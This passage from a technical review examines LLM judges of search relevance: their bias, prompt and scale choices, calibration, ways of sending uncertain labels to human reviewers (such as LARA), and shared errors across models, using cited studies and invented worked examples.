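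GPT-4o's labels raised the scores of the five neural runs more than those of the traditional runs. In an analysis of all the runs, the type of system accounted for more than half of the variation in these increases, a much larger share than for any other LLM. Yet GPT-4o also had the highest tau. Human raters already scored the neural systems higher, so a judge that exaggerates their lead can keep the order almost intact. But the same exaggeration could place a neural system above an equally good traditional one.

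Search systems that use an LLM to rank results might benefit even more. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, took the 100 passages that BM25 ranked highest for each query from 2019 and 2020, and had several LLM-based rankers put them in a new order. For comparison, they made "oracle" rankings, which follow the assessors' own grades. One oracle was in perfect order, and the others had a few good results swapped with bad ones. Models from Google's Gemini family then graded the passages. These are some of the nDCG scores for 2019:

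| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, not re-ranked | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| RankT5, an LLM trained to rank | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs of passages | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Oracle with its first and last results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | +0.033 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |

According to the human labels, both oracles beat both LLM rankers. Gemini's labels reverse the order, which Balog and colleagues consider clear evidence of bias toward LLM-based rankers.

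This test is hard to interpret, though, because Balog and colleagues built the oracles from the human labels, including any mistakes and unusual readings, so the oracles were bound to do well with those labels. A second person's labels would also have lowered the perfect oracle's score, and perhaps put an LLM ranker above it. BM25, which is not an LLM, gained about as much from Gemini's labels as the LLM rankers did, although the LLM rankers had less room to gain because nDCG can't exceed 1. A good control would be to score the oracles with labels from assessors whose judgments weren't used to build them.

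Two other rankers in the same data allow a cleaner comparison because both compared passages in pairs, one using Gemini 1.5 Flash and the other using FLAN-UL2, an older Google model. On the 2020 data, people scored the FLAN-UL2 ranking slightly higher (0.718 against 0.699), but the difference was not significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the Gemini ranking significantly higher (0.933 against 0.917), and two other Gemini judges also put it ahead. This is consistent with favoritism toward a related model, but it comes from only one pair of rankers.

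Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, did not seem to prefer text written by an LLM. Its scores hardly changed when Balog and colleagues replaced the passages in the perfect oracle ranking with versions that Gemini 1.5 Flash had rewritten. Alaofi and colleagues also cite an analysis of the 2023 runs that found no sign that GPT-4 or T5, used as judges, favored runs built with those models.

Borderline results could plausibly cause this kind of bias. A ranker that shares the judge's standard will rank the borderline results the judge accepts above those it rejects, so its top ten will resemble system B's with a high value of r. But these studies don't report how many borderline results each system returned, so they can't show how much of the bias comes from partial answers and how much from plain mistakes.

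### Where the errors do the most harm

LLM labels are well suited to sorting a large and varied set of search systems, for example to find the dozen worth a closer look, because the gaps between most pairs are much larger than the effect of a few borderline results. The labels are much less reliable for deciding which of two systems is better when both perform about equally well, especially if only one of them uses an LLM to rank results.

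LLM labels are also risky for comparing systems on a single query, because there are no other queries to average over and two or three misgraded results can decide which system looks better. Thomas and colleagues concluded in 2023 that LLM labels are as useful as human ones for finding the hardest queries, but knowing that a query is hard for most systems doesn't show which system handled it best.

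Absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. BM25's ranking for 2019 had an nDCG of 0.51 with human labels and between 0.69 and 0.77 with labels from three Gemini models. A company that required an nDCG of 0.7 to launch a search engine would reject BM25 based on the human labels but accept it based on labels from two of the three models. No fixed correction would solve this, because the LLM judges in TREC's 2025 track gave most runs slightly lower scores than people did.

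Precision over a short list is fragile because, as Fernandes and colleagues note, one relevant document more or less in the top ten changes a query's precision by 0.1. A borderline result whose grade moves from just below the cutoff for relevance to just above it causes that full change, while nDCG gives it only part of the credit for a higher grade. In the Brazilian court data, LLM labels preserved the ranking of systems better on nDCG than on precision.

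Mixing human and LLM labels can bias a comparison between search systems even if both sets of labels are good. Suppose human assessors graded every result that the older systems returned, and a new system finds passages that nobody has graded. If an LLM that grades more leniently than the assessors labels only those passages, it inflates only the new system's score. The errors would largely cancel if the LLM also graded the older systems' results.

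## Can better instructions, scales or comparisons improve agreement?

Telling an LLM judge to be strict, as Mansour and colleagues did for podcast segments, is the easiest way to stop it from grading too generously, but it doesn't necessarily make the judge better at telling good results from bad ones.

In the invented table of 200 pairs, with the cut at 1|2 so that grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, the LLM accepted 68 passages and the human rater accepted 50. Suppose one new instruction makes the LLM turn all its 2s into 1s. Suppose another helps it detect when a passage contains no answer, so it lowers 11 of the 22 passages that it had wrongly given a 2 and changes no other grades.

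| Judge | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | All errors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 7 | 32 | 0.62 |
| Stricter | 3 | 28 | 31 | 0.50 |
| Better reader | 14 | 7 | 21 | 0.73 |

The stricter judge overrates less but underrates more, so it makes almost as many errors as before, and its kappa falls. The judge that reads better makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other.

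Moving the threshold can still help if the judge is more lenient than the human raters it has to match, but the gain may not carry over to other labels. The LLMJudge team that always took the lower of two grades did not keep its gain on the test data.

### A fuller statement of the need

The Deep Learning track's queries came without the descriptions and narratives that TREC's older collections had. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* tests whether an LLM can write the missing parts. The LLM writes a title, a description and a narrative from the query and, in some versions, up to five relevant and five non-relevant documents. A judge then grades every passage against this text.

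The table gives kappas with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. They are calculated on four grades for the track's 2019 and 2020 passages and on three grades for Robust, the 2004 collection. The original topics for 2019 and 2020 contained only a query, while those for Robust also included a description and narrative written by people.

| What the judge received | 2019 | 2020 | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original TREC topic | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
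| A topic written from the query alone | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus one non-relevant document | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus one relevant document | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| The same, plus one document of each kind | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

A topic the LLM writes from the query alone barely helps, because it adds only the LLM's guess about what the searcher wanted. Adding one relevant and one non-relevant document shows how the assessor interpreted the query, and raises kappa by 0.05 to 0.06 on the track's passages. Adding more examples made little difference. The assessors graded more than 200 passages per query on average, so revealing two labels can't explain the gain.

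On Robust, gpt-oss-120b did much better with the human description than with any reconstruction of it. Its score with reconstructions never exceeded 0.44, even with more example documents. Qwen3-Next came closer, with 0.56 for reconstructions and 0.60 for the human topics.

The study also had eleven open models give yes-or-no labels on Robust, using the full human topics. Nine matched or beat the kappa of 0.64 that Thomas and colleagues got from GPT-4, and the best reached 0.80. Since every model had the full topic, these kappas don't show how much the description contributed. The sample's large share of relevant documents also makes high kappas easier to reach.

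Part of the effect of a fuller topic is to make the judge stricter. Given only the query, gpt-oss-120b rated 69% of the 2019 passages 1 or higher, compared with 44% for the assessors. A topic written from the query alone lowered the judge's share to 60%, and one written with two example documents lowered it to 62%. The two topics made the judge similarly strict, but only the one with examples clearly raised kappa, so the examples seem to have improved its judgment as well.

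The two examples helped less at the 1|2 cut. For the 2020 passages, they lowered the judge's acceptance rate from 21% with the bare query to 15%, the same as the assessors' rate. For the 2019 passages, they lowered it from 29% to 18%, although the bare-query rate was already close to the assessors' 27%.

Writing one topic per query takes little work, since every passage for that query can share it. The example documents take more work because a person has to label them first.

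### Rewording the prompt

Fuller topics also made four LLMs agree more with one another, raising their Fleiss' kappa from 0.39 to 0.43 for 2019 and from 0.43 to 0.49 for 2020. Greater agreement among LLMs would by itself be weak evidence of better judgment, as an experiment outside search shows.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, grade news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues. They then had Opus rewrite the clauses in the grading instructions that caused the most disagreement between the models. On the summaries, Krippendorff's alpha between the models rose by 0.07, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two kinds of text, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The rewriting used no human labels, so nothing steered the models toward the experts' reading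 of an unclear clause.

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, measured how much ordinary differences in wording matter. They collected prompts from 15 search and language researchers and from 15 LLMs, for yes-or-no, graded and pairwise judging. After discarding unusable ones, they had 24 prompts for each task and ran them on passages from 2020 and 2021. These are GPT-4o's average results, with the standard deviation between prompts in brackets:

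| Task | Prompts written by LLMs | Prompts written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, kappa | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.27 (0.31) |
| Four grades, kappa | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.22 (0.03) |
| Pairs in the human order | 85% (under 3 points) | 58% (37 points) |

Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that graded judging is the most sensitive to wording, but these figures suggest the opposite for GPT-4o. The graded prompts all did about equally well, while the yes-or-no prompts written by people varied widely. With a mean kappa of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.31, some of those yes-or-no prompts almost certainly had a negative kappa, meaning agreement was worse than chance. I suspect they had an outright fault, such as confusing instructions about the output, and not just a slightly worse definition of relevance.

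The graded kappas are lower than UMBRELA's published ones partly because GPT-4o judged a sample with similar numbers of passages at each grade where possible. UMBRELA's prompt was one of the best of the graded prompts for all three models in the study. With the two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, the other graded prompts averaged a kappa of 0.10 or less.

Starting from a tested prompt therefore avoids the worst results. Further rewording may or may not help, since it made little difference to GPT-4o's grades here but a large difference to GPT-4's labels in Thomas and colleagues' tests. Trying many versions is easy, but choosing between them requires human labels, and the version that agrees best with them may do so only because its strictness happens to fit those labels.

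### Written rules for borderline products

*Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Allegro's account of its own system, describes rules that people used before an LLM did. Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, labels products as exact matches, highly substitutable, substitutable, complementary or irrelevant, with an extra label for cases that are hard to decide. Its guidelines cover both clear and borderline cases. A compatible phone case from another manufacturer counts as an exact match, for example, but printer toner from another manufacturer is only highly substitutable. This distinction is a business decision, so nobody could work it out by reading the query more carefully.

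Two people independently labeled each query–product pair, and an expert settled their disagreements. Agreement between annotators rose from the 2023 round to the 2024 one. Allegro credits detailed guidelines and regular feedback, though practice may have helped too.

The company then based the LLM's prompt on the same guidelines. Removing the critical rules and the step-by-step instructions made the labels much worse, but removing the worked examples made them better. Example documents did help on TREC's queries, but those came from the same query and showed how the assessor interpreted it, which a fixed set of examples for all queries can't do.

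Even with the rules, the middle of the scale remained difficult. The next table gives F1 scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. F1 combines how often the LLM is correct when it assigns a label with the share of products deserving that label that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Label | Products | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10,413 | 0.94 |
| Highly substitutable | 607 | 0.51 |
| Substitutable | 387 | 0.33 |
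| Complementary | 719 | 0.83 |
| Irrelevant | 480 | 0.52 |

The LLM recognized complementary products far better than highly substitutable ones, even though they are nearly as rare and rare labels tend to have lower F1 scores. This may be because a phone case is a different kind of product from a phone, while "highly substitutable" and "substitutable" products differ only in degree. The LLM also scored low on irrelevant products, which is harder to explain, so its errors were not confined to the middle labels.

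Rules like these are expensive to develop. About 30 experts worked on Allegro's labels, which cover more than 380,000 pairs in four languages. The company also found that grading many products per request to save money can undo the benefit. For one small model, Gemma 4 4B, kappa with squared weights fell from 0.56 with one product per request to between 0.34 and 0.37 with ten.

### Yes or no, or a grade

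A yes-or-no prompt has no label for a partial answer. In *Beyond Yes and No*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in LLM rankers. They scored each document using the probability that the model assigned to each relevance label. For example, if the model assigns 20% to "not relevant" (0 points), 50% to "somewhat relevant" (1 point) and 30% to "highly relevant" (2 points), the document's score is the weighted average, 1.1.

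Averaged over eight datasets, nDCG for the top ten results was 0.477 with yes or no, 0.499 with three verbal labels and 0.497 with four. A numerical scale from 0 to 4 gave 0.502, and scales that went above 8 did worse. A scale from 0 to 2 was no better than yes or no, even though it also has three options, so adding a third option doesn't help by itself.

Zhuang and colleagues point out that a better order doesn't guarantee better labels. A ranker can put the documents in the right order but score every one of them too high, which would make it a poor judge.

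There is less evidence on LLM judges. The small models that Yu and colleagues tested overrated results less when they gave grades, which were then converted to yes or no at a cut point, than when they gave yes-or-no labels directly. This could mean that the models judged better, or only that the cut point set a stricter threshold.

In the yes-or-no labels for 2019, Gemma overrated 38% of the passages and underrated 4%, while Llama overrated 19% and underrated 11%. Llama made fewer errors in total, but much of the difference came from its being stricter, so which model is better depends partly on how strict a judge should be. Qwen was better than Mistral however strict a judge should be, because it overrated slightly fewer passages (21% against 22%) and also underrated slightly fewer (6% against 7%). Its kappa was higher too, at 0.42 compared with 0.37.

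For LLM judges in general, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the closest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Whichever scale is best, grades have a practical advantage over yes-or-no labels because researchers can compare them with a small set of human labels and then choose a cutoff without running the model again.

### Grading relevance in parts

In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) split relevance into four criteria and have the LLM grade each from 0 to 3 in a separate request. The last two columns show grades a judge might give the overnight passage ("it's always full by morning") and the passage about storing e-bike batteries.

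| Criterion | What it measures | Overnight | Battery care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | How precisely the passage answers the query | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage | How much of the passage deals with the query and related topics | 3 | 3 |
| Topicality | Whether the passage is about the whole query's subject | 3 | 2 |
| Contextual fit | Whether it gives relevant background | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | | 8 | 7 |

These scores can be added to give a relevance grade. A sum of 10 to 12 gets a 3, 7 to 9 gets a 2, 5 or 6 gets a 1, and anything lower gets a 0. Farzi and Dietz tuned these thresholds on the LLMJudge development set. Both example passages would get a 2, although the battery-care passage has no information about charging time. A passage can score well on three of the four criteria by being on the subject, so its sum can reach 9 even with a 0 for exactness.

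The other way is to send a fifth request, in which the LLM receives the query, the passage, the four grades and the track's definitions, and picks the final grade. This prompt is also lenient in places. It tells the model to give a 3 to a passage that is "primarily about the query", but the track's definitions allow a 3 only if the passage also answers the query.

With this second method, Llama 3 8B graded 4,412 of the LLMJudge passages:

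| Human grade | Passages | LLM gave the same grade | LLM gave a 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,994 | 39% | 41% |
| 1 | 1,233 | 20% | 65% |
| 2 | 808 | 74% | 86% |
| 3 | 377 | 26% | 90% |

Agreement was weakest on grade 1, and the LLM put about two thirds of those passages above the cutoff. In 1,009 cases, the LLM's grade differed from the assessor's by at least two steps, and it was higher in 92.2% of them. Farzi and Dietz describe passages that the assessor graded 0 and the LLM graded 2 as on topic but missing important details of the query.

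These counts give a kappa of 0.18 on four grades and 0.27 when the grades are split between 1 and 2. The same model with UMBRELA's single prompt reached 0.19 and 0.32 on nearly the same passages, so splitting relevance into parts did not improve agreement on labels. Making the judge stricter wouldn't help either, because the assessors had accepted 45% of the passages it graded 3, hardly more than the 38% they had accepted among those it graded 2.

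The criteria were slightly better than UMBRELA's prompt for ranking search systems, with a Kendall's tau of 0.952 compared with 0.931. But topicality alone reached 0.955, so the improvement probably didn't come from combining the criteria. The method does give a partial explanation of each grade, since a person checking the battery-care passage would see the 0 for exactness straight away. On Llama 3 8B, grading took about 5.4 times as long as with UMBRELA.

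### Comparing results instead of grading them

A judge that compares results for the same query doesn't need a fixed threshold. Doug Turnbull, who teaches courses on search, gives the example of a person rating films for the query "Rambo" who gives *Rambo III* five out of five, then sees *First Blood*, the original film, and gives it five as well. The first rating then looks too high. A rater who saw both films together could prefer *First Blood*. If the rater is in a generous mood, both films benefit equally and the preference stays the same.

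But the result that wins a comparison may still be useless. Measures such as precision need a relevance threshold that means the same thing for every query, and comparing results within single queries can't provide one.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, combine comparisons with yes-or-no criteria to get around this. Their method, RCP, has four steps:

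1. The LLM reads ten documents for one query and scores each from −5 to +5. The software keeps only the differences between scores, and repeats this with many overlapping groups of ten. A statistical model for tournaments, called Bradley–Terry, then gives each document one score that fits all the comparisons.
2. The LLM answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. Is it on the topic? Does it contain useful information? Does it discuss the particular thing in the query? Does it answer the question directly? Does it treat the topic in depth?
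3. A second model puts the tournament scores for all queries on one scale. It comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who took different exams with some questions in common. Here the documents are the students and the five criteria are the common questions.
4. Each document's predicted chances of passing the five criteria become a single value between 0 and 1, which replaces the relevance grade in nDCG.

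The third step uses this formula:

chance of a "yes" = σ(γ × (τ × s + α − β))

The tournament score is s, and σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Each criterion has a difficulty β and a sharpness γ, both the same for all queries. Each query has its own α, which shifts its scores up or down, and τ, which stretches or compresses them.

Suppose τ is 1 for two queries, and the best document for each has a tournament score of 2. Judged by these scores alone, the two documents would look equally good. For the "direct answer" criterion, Schmidt and colleagues estimated a difficulty of 0.71 and a sharpness of 1.16 on one group of datasets. If α is 1 for the first query, its best document has a 93% chance of passing. If α is −4 for the second query, because the LLM kept answering "no" about its documents, its best document has a 4% chance of passing, though a 66% chance of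 being on the topic.

Schmidt and colleagues tested RCP against 46 paid annotators, who graded 2,268 documents without seeing any scores or existing labels. The third step raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. When one document that the annotators found useful was paired with one that they didn't, RCP gave the useful one the higher value 91% of the time. The figure for the benchmarks' own labels was 65%, with ties counted as half. This comparison somewhat favors RCP, because the benchmark labels in this test were yes-or-no and tied on about half the pairs.

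The annotators also answered questions that closely resembled the LLM's criteria, so some of the agreement may come from a shared definition of relevance. NIST's grades for the Deep Learning track don't have this problem. When two passages for a query had different NIST grades, RCP put them in the same order as NIST 87% of the time for 2019 and 83% for 2020. A threshold can't affect this figure, so it is good evidence of judgment. The third step sets a separate threshold for each query, which no general instruction to be strict could do, but it never changes the order within a query.

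NIST's grades showed a significant difference between rerankers, the systems that reorder search results, in 51 of 182 comparisons. RCP also favored the same system as NIST's grades in all 51, though these were the clearer cases. The yes-or-no criteria without the tournament separated about as many pairs of systems as the full method, so this simpler version might be enough for comparing systems, though it leaves more documents tied.

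Circularity remains a concern because RCP may favor rerankers trained on LLM preferences. On one group of datasets, two such rerankers rose from the bottom two places out of 14 to the top two when RCP replaced the human labels. The annotators gave RCP some support, siding with it 79% of the time in 66 comparisons where it favored a reranker from that family and the benchmark labels favored the other reranker. Cohere, the company behind RCP, sells two of the other rerankers in the test.

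Grading the Deep Learning passages with RCP cost $3.72 per query, with about 287 passages per query. Halving the number of judgments reduced the cost to $1.87 and left the ranking of systems almost unchanged. Once a set of documents has been graded, any system that reorders them can be scored for free, but adding a new document requires more comparisons and a new calibration, which may change the values of the existing documents.

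## Can uncertain cases be found and sent to people?

Suppose five LLMs label 1,000 query–passage pairs as relevant or not relevant, and the majority decides. In this invented example, all five agree on 800 pairs and split on the other 200. Compared with careful human labels, the majority is wrong on 90 of the split pairs and 80 of the unanimous ones, so its error rate is 17%. If people relabel the 200 split pairs without mistakes, only the 80 errors on unanimous pairs remain, and the error rate falls to 8%.

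Relabeling 200 random pairs would take as much work but remove only about 34 errors, leaving an error rate of 13.6%. It is therefore better to have LLMs judge the clear cases and people judge the doubtful ones, provided that some signal distinguishes the two.

The reviewers also have to be better than the LLMs on the doubtful pairs, and they may not be, since people disagree about borderline results too. If the reviewers get 30 of the 200 wrong, the final error rate is 11%. Fewer wrong labels also don't always give a better ranking of search systems. In TREC's 2024 track, human help did not bring the ranking any closer to the fully manual one.

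### Calibration

The most obvious signal of doubt is the probability the LLM assigns to each grade. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the LLM is right. Of the passages it gives an 80% chance of being relevant, about 80% should be relevant.

To check this, researchers sort a sample of human-labeled passages into groups by predicted probability and compare the prediction with the human labels in each group. Here is an invented check on 1,000 passages:

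| Predicted chance of relevance | Passages | Relevant according to people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 6% | 4 points |
| 50% | 100 | 20% | 30 points |
| 90% | 400 | 60% | 30 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of passages. Here it is 17 points. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) also uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if not).

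Reviewers would find twice as many errors per passage in the 90% group, where the LLM seems nearly certain, as in the 50% group. Calling every passage in the 90% group "relevant" would be wrong 40% of the time, while calling every passage in the 50% group "not relevant" would be wrong 20% of the time.

Even a well-calibrated judge can help people choose which passages to review only if its wrong labels have lower confidence than its correct ones. People labeled 29% of all these passages relevant, so a judge that gave every passage a 29% chance of being relevant would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be no help in choosing which to review.

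### Four signals of doubt

With four grades, an LLM can be unsure between two grades on the same side of the relevance cut, and that doubt doesn't affect whether the passage counts as relevant. Suppose an LLM gives the overnight passage about e-bike charging a 5% chance of a 0, 42% of a 1, 45% of a 2 and 8% of a 3, and gives another passage 48%, 47%, 4% and 1%. The top two probabilities are closer for the second passage, but both are for grades below the 1|2 cut. At that cut, a reviewer should get the overnight passage because its chance of being relevant is close to even, at 53%, while the other passage's chance is 5%.

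The probabilities can also be nearly useless, as with the small models that were about as confident in their mistakes as in their correct grades. Jev, the model that chooses from fixed answers, does better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested it on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, and its confidence helped identify its errors on six of seven datasets with ordered grades.

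A judge can also state its confidence in words or as a number. Stated confidence is easy to collect from any model, but it may have little to do with accuracy. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra predict rolls of three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die and 0.4 when it revealed only that the die was weighted, although the predictions were about equally inaccurate in both cases.

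There is some evidence that an LLM's stated confidence helps a little in predicting human grades of search results. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, asked LLMs for a grade and a confidence score under eleven personality settings, then trained a classifier on the answers to predict human grades. The classifier was consistently worse without the confidence scores. However, confidence scores would have to be much more informative to show which individual labels are wrong than to improve a classifier.

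The third signal is whether a judge changes its answer when it grades the same item again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that LLM judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time but with each other only 76%, at a setting that makes their output fairly random. A judge that always misreads a query the same way will look certain on this test. For essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that repeated grading made the scores more precise but did not remove each judge's bias, and that much of the variation came from the randomness setting.

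Checking whether several models disagree, as in the opening example, can catch a misreading that only some of them make, but it costs several times as much as a single judgment.

The few direct comparisons don't show that any one method is clearly best. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), GPT-4o checked factual claims in three datasets, and its expected calibration error was large for all three measures: 0.20 to 0.40 for stated confidence, 0.22 to 0.41 for a measure based on probabilities, and a somewhat better 0.17 to 0.30 for a check of whether its judgments were consistent with each other.

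### Doubt that another label can't remove

An LLM may be unsure because it can't judge a passage, or because it correctly predicts that people would disagree. If half of all assessors would give the overnight passage a 1 and half a 2, an LLM that gives each grade a probability near 50% is accurate. Sending the passage to one reviewer then produces just one of two defensible grades.

Lail tried to separate these cases on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. The method estimates how far the LLM's prediction is likely to be from the real spread of human answers, and sends experts the items where that gap seems largest. With experts labeling a tenth of the items, this removed 83% more error than sending them the items with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well, so the benefit of the more complicated method is unproven.

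### LARA: choosing what people label

The best-tested scheme for search is LARA, short for LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments. Takehi and Sakai (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, developed it with Voorhees and with Soboroff, who had argued the same year against using LLMs to make relevance judgments. LARA starts with a fixed number of human labels to spend and works like this:

1. The LLM gives a probability for every possible grade of every query–document pair.
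2. For each pair, the software subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. A small margin means that two grades are almost equally likely.
3. A person labels the pair with the smallest margin.
4. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) uses all the human labels so far to convert the LLM's probabilities into better-calibrated ones.
5. The software recalculates the margins with the new probabilities, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the budget is gone.
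6. Every remaining pair gets its most likely grade under the calibrated probabilities.

In the hypothetical calibration check, step 4 would show that a predicted probability of 90% corresponds to an actual rate of about 60%, and LARA would start sending those passages to people.

Takehi and Sakai simulated this on four TREC collections, using Llama 3.1 70B as the LLM and revealing existing human labels as LARA selected pairs for human labeling. The table gives Kendall's tau between the resulting ranking of search systems and the ranking from the full set of human labels. Where there are two figures, human labels covered about 3% of the pairs for the first and 12.5% for the second.

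| Collection | LLM only | People only, top results first | LLM, people label random pairs | LLM, people label smallest uncalibrated margins | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-7 | 0.861 | 0.838 / 0.922 | 0.864 / 0.873 | 0.868 / 0.905 | 0.912 / 0.936 |
| TREC-8 | 0.788 | 0.790 / 0.913 | 0.792 / 0.806 | 0.802 / 0.847 | 0.889 / 0.925 |
| Robust | 0.948 | 0.793 / 0.898 | 0.947 / 0.948 | 0.950 / 0.965 | 0.957 / 0.968 |
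| TREC-COVID | 0.950 | 0.818 / 0.911 | 0.949 / 0.954 | 0.949 / 0.961 | 0.955 / 0.965 |

LARA did best in every row, but its lead was large only on TREC-7 and TREC-8. On TREC-8, the LLM's labels alone moved one of the 131 systems down 99 places. With LARA and 3% of the human labels, the largest drop was 36 places. On the other two collections, the LLM had little room to improve, since its rankings differed from the human ones by about as much as rankings based on different people's labels can differ from each other.

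Much of the gain on TREC-8 came from calibration rather than from the corrected labels. With about 170 human labels for nearly 87,000 pairs, LARA raised tau from 0.788 to 0.845, while the same number of labels without calibration raised it only to 0.789. That few corrections can't change much directly, but LARA can use them to detect that the LLM is too generous or too strict and adjust all the other labels. A better prompt gives some of the same improvement. With a prompt based on Bing's, the LLM alone reached 0.871 on TREC-8, and at the 12.5% budget LARA was barely ahead of the uncalibrated version (0.937 against 0.933).

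LARA can't make up for a poor judge. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on TREC-7, it reached 0.790 at the 12.5% budget, below the 0.922 that people achieved without an LLM.

*Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) divides the work by rank instead of by doubt. People judge the top three results from each system, and Llama 3.1 8B judges those ranked fourth to tenth. Otero and Parapar measured how well the combined labels preserved decisions about which systems differ significantly, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the 2019 Deep Learning passages, human labels alone scored 0.73. Adding LLM labels lowered the score to 0.61 when the LLM saw no examples, but raised it to 0.93 when the LLM saw two passages that people had labeled relevant to the same query. On TREC-8, where the documents are long, human labels alone scored 0.83, and adding LLM labels lowered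 the score to 0.73 or less even when the LLM saw examples. Leaving doubtful results out can therefore be better than having a weak model label them.

### Citations that split six models

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a benchmark in which people settled the cases that LLMs disagreed on. The researchers built a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to penguins, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. Six LLMs checked 624 pairs of a claim and the web page it cited, deciding whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts.

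The six models were unanimous on 870 of the 1,248 decisions and split on 378, of which 263 were about relevance and 115 about factual support. A person settled the split cases. Individual models matched that person on 38% to 85% of the split relevance cases and 43% to 67% of the split support cases. These rates are low partly because they leave out the easier cases, on which all six models agreed. Most of the splits were mild. A single model dissented in 44% of them, and the models divided evenly in only 12%.

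The task should be easier than grading search results. As with TREC's support labels, the judge doesn't have to guess what a searcher wanted, and here it gives only a yes or no.

The models split on 42% of the relevance decisions, mostly because the prompt asked both whether the page was on the same topic and whether it provided supporting information. For the planted claim that a Taylor series is a *finite* sum, a calculus textbook is on topic but contradicts the claim. Models that stressed the topic would accept it, and models that stressed support would reject it. Sending all 263 cases to a person is an expensive way to deal with one ambiguous instruction, so it makes sense to read a few dozen split cases first and look for a common cause.

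### Errors that all the models share

Models make many of the same mistakes, which is why 80 errors remain after review in the opening example. All five models chose the same wrong label on each of them. If each model were wrong on 20% of the pairs, independently of the others, all five would be wrong together on fewer than one pair in 1,000.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for judges that choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

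equivalent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For these three, ρ was 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgments per item, from five smaller models with two prompts each, were equivalent to 3.5. Combining strong and weak models gave more independent evidence than adding more strong ones, so a weaker model may help identify uncertain cases even if its own labels are poor.

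Rao and Callison-Burch found that the LLM judges also repeated 96% of the mistakes Jev was surest of, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these may be cases where the models and the human raters followed different conventions. But the shared errors explain why passing Jev's doubtful cases to another LLM raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared errors also undermine methods that estimate accuracy from agreement alone, because these methods usually assume independent errors.

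### A random audit

To estimate the number of shared errors, people have to label some of the pairs that were not flagged. Suppose they label 100 of the 800 unanimous pairs, chosen at random, and find ten errors. The estimated error rate is 10%, or 80 errors among the 800. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 17%, so the true number could be from about 45 to 140. Labeling 300 pairs and finding 30 errors would narrow the interval to roughly 7% to 13%.

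The auditors shouldn't see the LLMs' labels before giving their own. In the citation benchmark, the reviewer examined the models' decisions and confirmed the 870 unanimous ones, which is weaker evidence than if the reviewer had judged them blind. It also helps to have a second person label the same audit sample. If two people disagree on eight of the 100 pairs, ten disagreements with the LLMs are not much of a problem.

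Labels from flagged pairs can't replace the audit. In the example, the LLMs are wrong on 45% of the flagged pairs, so judging them by those pairs alone would make them look far worse than they are. Comparing that rate with the audit's 10% does show that the flag works. If the audit had found an error rate of 40%, reviewing random pairs would find errors nearly as often.

### Correcting the score instead of the labels

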